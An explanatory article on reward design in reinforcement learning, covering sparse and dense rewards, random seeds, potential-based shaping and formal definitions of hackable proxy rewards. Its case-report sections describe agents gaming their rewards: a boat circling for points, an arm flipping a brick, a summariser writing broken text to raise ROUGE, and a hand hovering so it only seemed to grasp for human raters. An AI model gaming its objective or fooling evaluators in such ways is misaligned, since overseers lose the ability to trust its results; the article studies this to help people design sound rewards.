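# Reward design in reinforcement learning: why rewards are hard to specify, why trained agents are fragile, and how training losses differ from goals in use

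## Rewards, losses and scores: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After acting, the agent receives a number, called the reward, rather than being shown the correct action. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions leading to higher reward become more likely. Researchers have used the method to play Atari games and Go, control robots and train language models.

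Reward design means writing the rule that calculates the agent's numerical reward. In basic reinforcement learning, that rule is the only description of the task used in training, so an error in it becomes an error in what the agent learns. The example of a simulated robot arm that has to place a block on a mark shows why writing the rule is harder than it sounds.

### The training loop

At each step the simulator supplies a state, which consists of the arm's joint positions and speeds and the positions of the block and the mark. The policy, usually a neural network, turns the state into an action. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which used an arm of this kind, each action consisted of four numbers, three for where the gripper should move next and one for the gap between its two fingers. The simulator carries out the action and works out the new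 state, and the reward function returns a reward for the step. An episode is a sequence of steps from a fresh starting position to a time limit.

After a batch of steps or episodes, the learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters a little, and the arm collects more experience with the changed policy. This loop repeats many times. Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) trained arms for about three million steps per task in *Support2Sim*, a system that rebuilds photographed scenes in simulation. At ten actions a second, that is about 83 hours of simulated movement for one policy.

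Reaching for the block earns nothing by itself if only placing it counts, so the algorithm has to credit early actions with later rewards. It does this through the return, the sum of rewards from the current step onwards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.98, the value that Andrychowicz and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 13% of the same reward now, so the choice of γ can change which behaviour is best.

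A few algorithms recur throughout the literature. Q-learning estimates the return that would follow each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. The deep Q-network (DQN) computes these estimates with a neural network. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) extends this approach to continuous actions, such as motor commands, by training one network, the critic, to estimate returns and another, the actor, to output actions for which the critic estimates high returns. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's action probabilities directly, in proportion to the returns that followed each action. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient method that explicitly limits how far one update may move the policy. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) restrains updates in a similar way with less computation, by clipping its objective so that large changes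 bring no further gain.

### Four quantities

Four different numbers describe how well the arm is doing, and different people choose them.

| Quantity | For the arm | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Task metric | Whether the block is on the mark at the end of the episode | Whoever wants the block moved |
| Reward function | For example, closeness of gripper to block plus height of block, at every step | The engineer who sets up training, or the makers of a benchmark |
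| Training loss | For example, the error in the predicted returns | The inventors of the algorithm; the engineer picks the algorithm and its settings |
| Reported score | For example, the success rate of the best saved policy, averaged over several training runs | The researchers who write the paper, within the habits of their field |

Researchers must decide even how to measure success at the task. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a pick-and-place episode as a success if the box ended within 7 cm of its target. Chopra and colleagues were far stricter. They required the object to be at its goal, out of the fingers and almost motionless for the whole final second, with the neighbouring objects no more than about a centimetre from where they started.

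The reward function can be very different from the task metric. In *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020), the task is complete when the arm has lifted a block 4 cm off the desk. The reward during the approach is 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance from gripper to block. It becomes 1 once the arm grasps the block and 2.25 once the block is up. If d is in metres, the reward per step is 0.005 at 30 cm, 0.24 at 10 cm and 0.90 at 1 cm. The task metric doesn't include this distance, but the designers added it to the reward so that the algorithm could learn from gradual improvements. A reward that stands in for the task metric in this way is called a proxy reward.

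The training loss is further off still. DQN minimises the average of

(Q(s, a) − y)², where y = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the return from action a in state s, and y is a slightly better-informed estimate, made one step later from the reward r and the next state s′. A low loss therefore means that the predictions agree with one another. Suppose the reward is −1 at every step until the block is in place, and the arm never touches the block. With γ = 0.98, the return is −1/(1 − 0.98) = −50. A network that outputs −50 for every state and action has zero loss on this experience, even though the arm never succeeds.

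Policy-gradient losses have even less to do with performance. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a teaching page on policy optimisation, builds the loss by multiplying the log-probability of each action by the return of its episode, averaging, and reversing the sign. At the current policy, with data that policy has just gathered, the downhill direction of this loss is the direction that raises expected return. This no longer holds after one update, and an engineer who keeps minimising the loss on the same batch can drive it towards minus infinity while the policy gets worse. OpenAI advises readers to ignore the loss and watch the average return. But the average return measures only what the reward function rewards, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the agent has done the intended task.

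The reported score usually describes a policy that somebody selected from several versions. Chopra and colleagues tested the policy every 100,000 steps on 16 fixed starting positions, kept the version with the highest success rate, and then measured that version on 128 new starting positions. The new positions matter because the selected version's success rate on the original 16 would overstate how well it performs.

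### Sparse and dense rewards

The obvious way to close the gap between reward and task is to reward only the task metric. Such a reward is sparse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey, gives its natural form as +1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 everywhere else. A dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps. Some tasks supply one naturally. For a walking robot, it can be the gap between the robot's actual and instructed speed. For placing a block, the designer has to build a dense reward by adding terms that guide learning towards the goal, a practice called reward shaping. The distinction between sparse and dense is loose. The lifting reward that *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* labels sparse still gives 1 for touching the block and 1.25 for grasping it.

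An untrained arm moves more or less at random and almost never places a block, so with a truly sparse reward, almost every episode earns the same total. When the totals are the same, the algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another. Andrychowicz and colleagues isolated this effect in a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target pattern. At 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so random flipping will practically never reach the target. DQN solved the problem only up to 13 bits.

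A dense reward has the opposite fault, since it rewards things other than the task itself. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, argued that reward design is hard because the reward has to encourage the behaviour the designer wants and also be something an algorithm can learn from. In one of his examples, a stacking arm was rewarded for the height of a block's bottom face and learned to tip the block over. This is reward hacking, in which an agent collects high reward by behaviour that defeats the purpose of the task. The basic dilemma is that a reward that matches the goal may give no signal to learn from, and adding a signal may make the reward match some other goal.

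A clear recent example comes from Chopra and colleagues, who trained robot arms with PPO on four placing tasks and changed only the reward between the two versions. Their sparse reward was 1 for success at the final step and 0 otherwise. Their dense reward rose in stages: up to 1.2 for approaching the object, 4 to 5 for grasping it, 5 to 5.9 for lifting it, 6 to 7 for carrying it over the goal, and 10 for success, less some penalties. Both versions failed all 128 trials on every task. With the sparse reward, the arm never reached the object from an ordinary start, although 40% of its training episodes began with the hand already above the object or holding it. With the dense reward, it reached the object in all four tasks, and in one of them, placing a banana on a box, it lifted the banana in 119 of 128 trials but never placed it.

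A policy that imitated a scripted controller succeeded in 91% of trials on the same four tasks, so the placements were feasible. It is less clear why the dense version failed. Holding the banana in the air already earns more than half of the top score, which may weaken the incentive to complete the remaining stages, but three million steps may also have been too few. The reward kept rising despite the failure, so anyone judging by reward alone would have thought training was progressing steadily.

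Andrychowicz and colleagues encountered both faults with the same robot arm. DDPG with a binary reward solved none of their three tasks (pushing, sliding, and pick-and-place). They then tried shaped rewards based on the distance between object and goal, which also failed. They suggest that this was because the shaped rewards differed greatly from the success condition and because they punished moving the box in a wrong direction, so some arms learned not to touch it.

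Hindsight experience replay keeps the binary reward and changes the data. After a failed episode, it stores the same movements a second time, with the place where the object ended up as the goal. The episode counts as a success under that goal, so the rewards now differ from step to step and the algorithm can learn from them. DDPG with this addition solved all three tasks almost perfectly, though for pick-and-place half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. The method suits tasks where any outcome could have been the goal, and algorithms that can learn from relabelled data. In *RoboBallet* (2025), which plans reaching movements for several robots at once, the method did about as well as a carefully tuned shaped reward.

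Demonstrations can also help, within limits. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) describes a method that used them to stack three blocks with a 99% success rate, on a reward given only when every block was in place. With four blocks, the rate fell to 1%. It rose to 91% when the researchers switched to a reward that counted each block in its place, while judging success the same way. A second variant of the method improved less, from 54% to 73%.

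The dilemma therefore matters little on some tasks. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to bring a crystal to a target orientation. A reward of −1 per step and +100 at the target slowed training compared with a dense reward, but the agent reached the same performance by the end. *Trajectory Planning of Robotic Manipulator in Dynamic Environment Exploiting DRL* (2024) trained a simulated arm, which learned faster with the dense reward on an empty table but did better overall with the sparse one when an obstacle moved about at random. The deciding factor in most of these cases seems to be how often the agent reaches the goal, or something the algorithm can treat as the goal, before it has learned anything. Aligning a crystal, which a few lucky turns can do, is a much easier case than stacking four blocks.

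### Chance and random seeds

A classifier that learns to label photographs works through a fixed dataset with correct labels. Different initial weights change its route through training, but every run gets the same photographs, and a wrong answer on one does not remove the next. The arm's policy, however, determines its own data, so early luck affects later training. If the gripper happens to close around the block early on, the next updates make grasping more likely, and later episodes contain more grasps to learn from. If it never does, the data contain only failures, and the policy may settle into behavior that rarely varies enough to find anything better. Irpan's theory, which he did not test, is that reinforcement learning is unstable because of this feedback and because the only supervision is a single number.

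Researchers run the same code with several random seeds to see how much of a result is luck. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and it fixes the chance elements of a run, including the initial weights, the starting positions and the exploratory movements. Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, a very small task with a helpful dense reward, changing only the seed. Seven runs worked and three did not. This is one programmer's experience with one algorithm in 2018, and the failure rate will not carry over to other settings. But it makes any comparison of two reward functions suspect if it rests on a single run of each. For instance, the intervals that Chopra and colleagues give around their success rates cover only variation between test episodes, and a second training run with another seed might have stalled at a different stage.

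Researchers who train with several seeds must also choose how to combine the runs into one score. Andrychowicz and colleagues plotted the average of five seeds with a band of one standard deviation. The block-stacking percentages in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* are medians across seeds of each run's best success rate, so a run that reached 91% once and then got worse still counts as 91%. The median of the final success rates could therefore be lower than the reported figure, but not higher.

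## Case reports of agents that scored well and failed the task

Most case reports of failed rewards come from researchers who were working on something else, such as a benchmark of racing games, a robot that stacks bricks or a program that summarises news. They chose a reward, trained an agent and found that its score rose but it didn't do the task. Three reports from 2016 and 2017 became standard examples and give enough detail to work out why the behaviour scored well.

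### CoastRunners

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark of racing games and used the game's own score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, but get none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but the agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

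Circling the lagoon scored well because the targets there reappeared after the boat hit them. To use invented figures, if a normal race takes two minutes and earns 1,000 points, while one circle takes five seconds and earns 50, the circling boat collects 1,200 points in two minutes. It can also keep scoring after the other boats have finished.

The reward in CoastRunners was exactly the score that the game's makers intended, so the failure was not a programming error. Irpan praises Atari games as a testing ground because the goal in every game is to maximise the score, so nobody has to define a reward. CoastRunners shows that a game's score is not always a suitable reward, because OpenAI wanted the boat to race and the score measured something else.

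Irpan's sparse alternative would give +1 for finishing within a set time and nothing otherwise. It removes the incentive to circle, but an untrained boat would hardly ever receive the reward. OpenAI suggested learning from human play or human ratings, and thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling, but reported no test of this. Training on human ratings can also fail. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned from human judgements to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only seemed to grasp the object.

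### The block-stacking arm

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm made no progress from an ordinary start, so they added rewards for intermediate stages.

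| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick is on the second | 1.00 |

The fullest version also had smooth terms, worth up to 0.125 for approaching the brick and between 0.25 and 0.5 for carrying it towards the other brick.

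Popov and colleagues gave the arm a grasping reward when the brick was 3 cm up, reasoning that this could happen only if the arm was holding it. While they were designing the reward, the program measured the height of the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to collect the reward by flipping the brick over.

Later accounts by Irpan and by Krakovna and colleagues identify the point as the brick's bottom face, which moves to the top when the brick turns over, and describe the reward as depending on how high that face was. A reader asked why the arm hadn't put the brick upside down on the other one, which would have raised the face further. A reply, apparently from Krakovna, corrected the description, saying that the arm received a fixed bonus once the face was above 3 cm. This agrees with the table Popov and colleagues published. The correction matters because lifting the brick high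 would have earned more than flipping it if the reward had grown with height. A flip instead earned the same fixed bonus as a proper lift and was easier to do.

Popov and colleagues encountered two other failures while designing the reward. In one, the arm learned a grip that was useless for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. Such a gap can trap an agent, as the published values show. Holding the brick close to its destination earns up to 0.5 per step, and a finished stack earns 1. If letting go means five steps with no reward, the arm loses up to 2.5 points, which it recovers within five steps of finishing the stack. Stacking clearly earns more over a 150-step episode, but an arm that tries small variations in its behavior loses reward before it discovers the higher reward for stacking.

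The researchers' trained policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starts, so the flipped brick was a fault they found and fixed during development. Some short retellings leave this out.

### The summariser and ROUGE

ROUGE is a family of automatic scores that compare a summary with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two share. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Neither score measures whether the summary is grammatical or true.

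In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) first trained a model in the usual way, to predict the next word of human summaries of news articles. They then continued training with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling words from its probabilities and another by always taking the likeliest word. The algorithm made the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the other and less probable if it scored lower. They also trained a third model on both objectives at once.

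To check the result, human raters judged summaries of 100 test articles without knowing which model had written them. Five people scored each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores wrote the worst summaries by both human measures. Its most common fault was ending summaries with short, broken sentences. One summary, of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix, trails off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the word-prediction model's summary of the same article scored 41.58.

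The same example shows why such text scores well. The summary says that Jenson Button, a driver who never started the race, "has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain." A sentence about Lewis Hamilton in the human summary contains eight of those words in the same order. A false and ungrammatical statement can therefore overlap with the human summary almost as much as a correct one.

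Switching to ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, didn't help. The summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. Keeping word prediction in the objective did help, because it penalizes unnatural word sequences. The combined model scored somewhat lower on ROUGE than the model trained on ROUGE alone, but it got the best human ratings. Its lead over the model trained only on word prediction is small, and Paulus and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

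This case has the best evidence of the three. The researchers suspected in advance that a model could game ROUGE, trained the same model design on different objectives, and asked people to judge the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. But they compared only one trained model per objective, so the drop in readability might be larger or smaller in another run.

A follow-up, *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018), kept ROUGE and added rewards for covering the important content and for logical consistency. The combination beat a ROUGE-only reward on all four automatic measures. Human raters also preferred it to an earlier summariser on relevance and readability. But the earlier summariser was not trained on ROUGE, so that comparison doesn't show that the extra rewards fixed the problem Paulus and colleagues found.

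### When leaving early pays

Irpan also describes a colleague who was teaching an agent to navigate a room. An episode ended without a penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. The agent often received negative rewards and rarely received positive ones, so it learned to leave as fast as it could.

Irpan gives no figures, but suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step, presumably to make it hurry, and gains 10 points for reaching a goal 20 steps away.

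- Walking to the goal: 20 × (−1) + 10 = −10
- Leaving at once: about 0, or −1 if the step out of the room counts

Leaving scores 9 or 10 points more than walking to the goal, so an algorithm that maximises return perfectly will teach the agent to leave. Discounting hardly matters, since walking to the goal is worth about −9.8 with γ = 0.98.

The designer could raise the reward at the goal to 30, which makes finishing worth +10, or subtract 50 points for leaving. Either change makes finishing the best choice, but the agent may still not learn to finish. Suppose episodes stop after 100 steps. With the new penalty, an agent that hasn't found the goal loses about 50 points by leaving at once, but 100 by wandering until the episode ends. It can settle on leaving before it ever reaches the goal, in which case training fails even though the reward ranks all three behaviours correctly.

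### Reward hacking and poor local optima

Irpan uses the term reward hacking only for solutions that earn more reward than the one the designer intended, and he calls such cases the exception. He argues that agents much more often get stuck in a poor local optimum, a behaviour that small changes don't improve even though a very different behaviour would earn more.

Irpan's example is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that can move only forwards or backwards. Its reward is its forward speed, which is reasonable for running. In one training run, the robot learned to travel on its back. Irpan guesses that it first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, then that a strong push turned the fall into a flip that earned slightly more. Once it landed on its back every time, he suggests, wriggling forward was easier to learn than getting up and running. He didn't test this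 explanation, but it fits the fact that a policy produces its own training data.

A designer can often tell whether the reward or the learning was at fault by comparing the agent's reward with what the intended behaviour would have received. The boat scored more by circling than it could have in any normal race, so the reward was at fault. The learning was at fault in the HalfCheetah case, because the agent ran on its back when it could have run faster upright.

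The other two cases are less clear-cut. On the published values, flipping the brick earned as much as lifting it but only a quarter of what stacking earned. The grasping term had a loophole, but the total reward still favoured the finished stack, so the arm was also stuck in a local optimum. With ROUGE, a word-for-word copy of the human summary gets the highest score and is readable. The model couldn't produce that copy, and among the summaries it could produce, broken ones often scored better. The comparison is therefore useful only with behaviour that the agent could realistically learn.

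The difference matters because a remedy for one kind of failure can make the other worse. A better search for high returns would help HalfCheetah get onto its feet, but it would only make the boat circle more efficiently. Popov and colleagues provide some evidence that a learning failure can be fixed without changing the reward. Their arm learned nothing from ordinary starts when it was rewarded only for a finished stack, but with the same reward it learned the task for every random seed when episodes began at points along a successful trajectory. To get those starting points, they needed a policy that could already do the task.

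Irpan bases his claim about which failure is more common on experience. He doesn't count cases of either kind, though his pendulum runs show that training can fail often under a helpful reward. His claim is also about the algorithms of 2018, and agents that explore better should get stuck less often and find more loopholes.

### How far the cases can be trusted

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. It can also expose a mistaken assumption, such as OpenAI's belief that points would track progress in a race. But it can't show how often designers make such mistakes, and these cases are a poor sample because of how they came to be published.

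Researchers pass on the striking cases. Irpan was at first annoyed by OpenAI's post about the boat because he found its point obvious, but he then used it himself because it had the most compelling video he could find. He also says he usually cites papers for their negative examples and leaves out the positive ones. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020 from existing lists and from contributors. Such lists leave out the rewards that worked, so the total can't be used to calculate how often rewards fail. Adding the lists together would also count some cases more than once, since the boat and the brick appear in several of them.

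Many other failures are never published. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collected stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures by repeatedly selecting those with the best scores. Contributors described their own work, and the collection was fact-checked. It notes that such stories rarely fit the standard format of a scientific paper, so the published cases could exaggerate how often rewards fail or omit most failures.

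Some of the best-known stories are second-hand. Irpan repeats two that he finds plausible, though he has seen no video of them. In the first, a simulated arm's target point was defined relative to a table that was not fixed to the floor. The arm knocked the table over, and the target landed next to the arm. In the second, a robot was rewarded for how far a nail went into its hole, and it punched the nail in with its own limbs. When the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail. The second story illustrates how fixing a reward can open a new loophole, but without the reward functions nobody can check the explanation for either story.

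Even the first-hand reports leave out the figures needed to calculate a failure rate. OpenAI doesn't say how many times it trained the boat, or how many other games in its benchmark had a misleading score. Popov and colleagues trained ten agents for each condition in their main experiments, but don't say how many flipped the brick during the design work. Estimating how often people write faulty rewards requires studies that give many designers the same task and count successes as well as failures.

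## Theory: when a substitute reward preserves the intended behaviour

Case reports show that a plausible reward can favour the wrong behaviour, but designers cannot use them to tell a safe reward from a faulty one in advance. Designers can do this mathematically for small, fully specified problems. The theory usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, fixed probabilities for which state follows each action, a reward function and a discount factor. The reward is called Markov because it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Most of the theory compares policies by their expected return and does not consider how an algorithm would find them.

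### The pacing loop

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, five steps from a goal worth 10 points. To help it along, the designer adds 1 point for each step towards the goal and charges nothing for a step back. With γ = 0.99, an agent that steps forward, back, forward and back for ever collects

1 + 0 + γ² + 0 + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) = 1/0.0199 ≈ 50.3

An agent that walks straight to the goal collects 4.9 points in bonuses and 9.6 for the goal, 14.5 in all, and then the episode ends. This is less than the loop is worth, so the best policy under this reward never finishes. A goal worth 50 would be just enough to make finishing the better choice, but only at this discount factor. At γ = 0.999 the loop is worth about 500, and without discounting its value has no limit.

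A penalty for every step doesn't necessarily stop an agent from going back and forth to collect reward. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the main theorem about shaping, gives an example in which the agent loses 1 point for each step, earns 3 for each step in the right direction, and earns 100 for reaching the goal. A step forward and a step back still gain it 1 point overall, so without discounting, it can earn more by repeating them enough times than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

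The designer could instead subtract 1 point for every step that doesn't lead towards the goal and give 0 for the others. Pacing then loses points, and the best policy is to walk to the goal. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox still counts this reward as faulty because it measures agreement with the designer's idea of the route. If someone moves the goal, or the designer was wrong about which steps lead there, the agent will follow the wrong route.

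### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a kind of bonus that avoids the loop without fixing the route. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be minus the distance to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back. To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the discounted bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

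[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

In the sum of discounted bonuses, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as does γ²Φ(s₂), and the later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. On an endless path with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows. It is also zero if the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero. In both cases the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

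In the corridor, with Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal, the totals from five steps away are:

| Behaviour | Return with 1 point per forward step | Return with the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Pace to and fro for ever | 50.3 | 5.0 |
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 5.0 |

The potential-based bonus gives all three 5 points. Wiewiora (2003) says in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the method guarantees no cycle of states brings a net benefit. This is exactly true without discounting. With γ = 0.99 and these negative potentials, a round trip at the start of the corridor yields about 0.1, but pacing has no advantage because the agent would collect the same 5 points whatever it did.

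The theorem holds only if the potential depends on the state alone and the bonus uses the same γ as the return. Without discounting, every policy must also eventually reach an end state that yields no further reward and whose potential is set to zero. Time limits make it easy to break these conditions by accident. If the corridor episode stops after 100 steps wherever the agent is, the leftover term is γ¹⁰⁰Φ(s₁₀₀), or 0.37 times the final potential. An agent one step from the goal at that moment gets about 1.5 points more than one still at the start, so the bonus rewards being near the goal when time runs out. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off removes this incentive.

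Many common bonuses don't have the required form. Some researchers reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states so that it explores. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that such bonuses can change which policy is best and cites the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent stays with a source of random novelty and neglects the task. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the same fault leads an agent to keep seeking out risky situations.

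A bonus without this form can still be harmless in a particular environment, as the penalty for wrong steps is in Knox's grid. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the 1999 theorem by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Potentials are useful in practice because designers can rely on them without knowing how the environment works.

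### What shaping does to learning speed

Preserving the best policy doesn't mean that an algorithm will find it sooner. Wiewiora worked out exactly what the bonus does to Q-learning when the agent stores a separate estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. He compared an agent that receives the bonus with one that receives no bonus but starts with every estimate raised by Φ(s). Given the same experience, both agents change their estimates by the same amount at each update:

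change ∝ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

One agent receives the two potentials as reward, while the other already has them in its estimates. Raising the estimates of all actions in a state by the same amount doesn't change the differences between them, so the two agents also behave identically under the usual exploration rules.

Shaping is therefore equivalent to an initial guess about how good each state is. Klassen points out that the ideal guess is the best return obtainable from the state. With this guess as the potential, the expected immediate reward is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every worse action, so the agent doesn't need to look beyond the next step. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task.

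In practice the designer estimates them. Ng and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where an agent crossed from one corner to the opposite one and lost 1 point per step. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and at random otherwise. They reasoned that the agent would advance about 0.8 squares per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a grid with numbered flags to collect in order, they based the potential on how many flags the agent already had. This resembles the staged rewards for stacking bricks, except that the agent would lose the points if it lost a flag.

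A bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent must reach a goal as fast as possible. If the initial estimates are too low, the time Q-learning needs to reach the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it tries others. A designer who underestimates the states' values can therefore satisfy every condition of the theorem and still get an agent that never reaches the goal in the time available.

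### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, dropped the requirement that a reward preserve the best policy. They fix an agent with its learning algorithm, a set of candidate rewards, a range of environments and a fitness function, which plays the part of the task metric. Each candidate r produces a history h, the record of everything the agent does while learning from r. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest expected fitness:

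r* = the r that maximises E[Fitness(h)]

Since h includes the learning period, early mistakes count against a reward. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system in which language models write rewards, uses a more recent version that scores only the trained policy. In both versions the best reward depends on the learning algorithm, so a reward can be optimal for one agent and poor for another in the same environment.

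One experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how much an optimal reward can differ from the task. An agent lived in a small grid with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it one step after opening the box. Fitness was the number of meals. In one condition, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half, so the agent could not raise its fitness in the first half.

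The researchers tried 54,000 rewards, each a table of values for combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry in most situations but only −0.01 when a box was half open, which made opening boxes attractive in itself. The agent practised on empty boxes for 10,000 steps and began eating at nearly its full rate as soon as food appeared. With the best reward based only on eating, it had to start learning about boxes once food appeared. A second grid, Hungry Thirsty, gave a similar result, with a reward that penalised thirst although fitness depended only on food.

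The candidates included rewards based on eating, so the search was bound to find one that did at least as well. The useful evidence is that the best reward did not describe the task, so an engineer who judged it by that standard would have rejected it.

### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute such results to the agent's limits. An agent with unlimited computation and a suitable model could work out that opening boxes leads to food, but a limited agent can't. The designer can use the reward to make up for this.

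Their simplest experiment limited how far ahead an agent could plan. The world was a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors, and a worm lay at the end of one of them. The designer wanted the agent to eat as many worms as possible. If the agent is rewarded only for eating and plans three steps ahead, it predicts the same reward for every action when the worm is seven steps away, so it wanders at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the agent hadn't taken recently in its current location, and searched for the best weights at each planning depth.

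The bonus made the agent search the corridors systematically, and at some planning depths it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. It made no difference at depth 0, where the agent doesn't use its reward, or from depth 8 upwards, where the agent can always look ahead as far as the food. Sorg and colleagues expect that elsewhere, too, the benefit will be greatest at some middle level of ability, and they conjecture that an unlimited agent would get none.

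In another version, the agent could plan without limit but saw the worm only when standing on it. The weight on the recency bonus was now almost seven times the weight on eating.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.09 |
| Acting at random | 60 |
| Best reward found, with the recency bonus | 745 |
| Unlimited agent that remembers where it has looked | 1,153 |

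The agent rewarded for exactly what the designer wanted did far worse than chance. It treated its partial view as the full state of the world and planned from a wrong model. The agent with the recency bonus had the same wrong model, but the bonus kept it moving.

These worlds were tiny, and the researchers built most of them to expose a particular weakness. But Sorg and colleagues tested whether the rewards were tuned too closely to one world. In two further grids, where the agent's model was wrong about one spot, the best reward encouraged the agent to avoid places it predicted badly. The reward found in either grid worked nearly as well in the other, and so did a version with rounded weights.

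Potential-based shaping does not help an unlimited planner in this way, and it never makes a worse policy outscore a better one, whereas the recency bonus does change the ranking of policies. A planner that could see the worm and plan any distance ahead would probably eat less with that bonus than without it, since touring old squares would earn more reward than taking the shortest route to food. A reward that compensates for a weak agent may therefore have to be replaced when the agent improves.

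### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise test for whether improving a policy on a proxy can make it worse at the real task. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

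J₂(π′) > J₂(π) and J₁(π′) < J₁(π)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give the same return to two policies whose true returns differ.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, a proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a plan above one that cleans more rooms.

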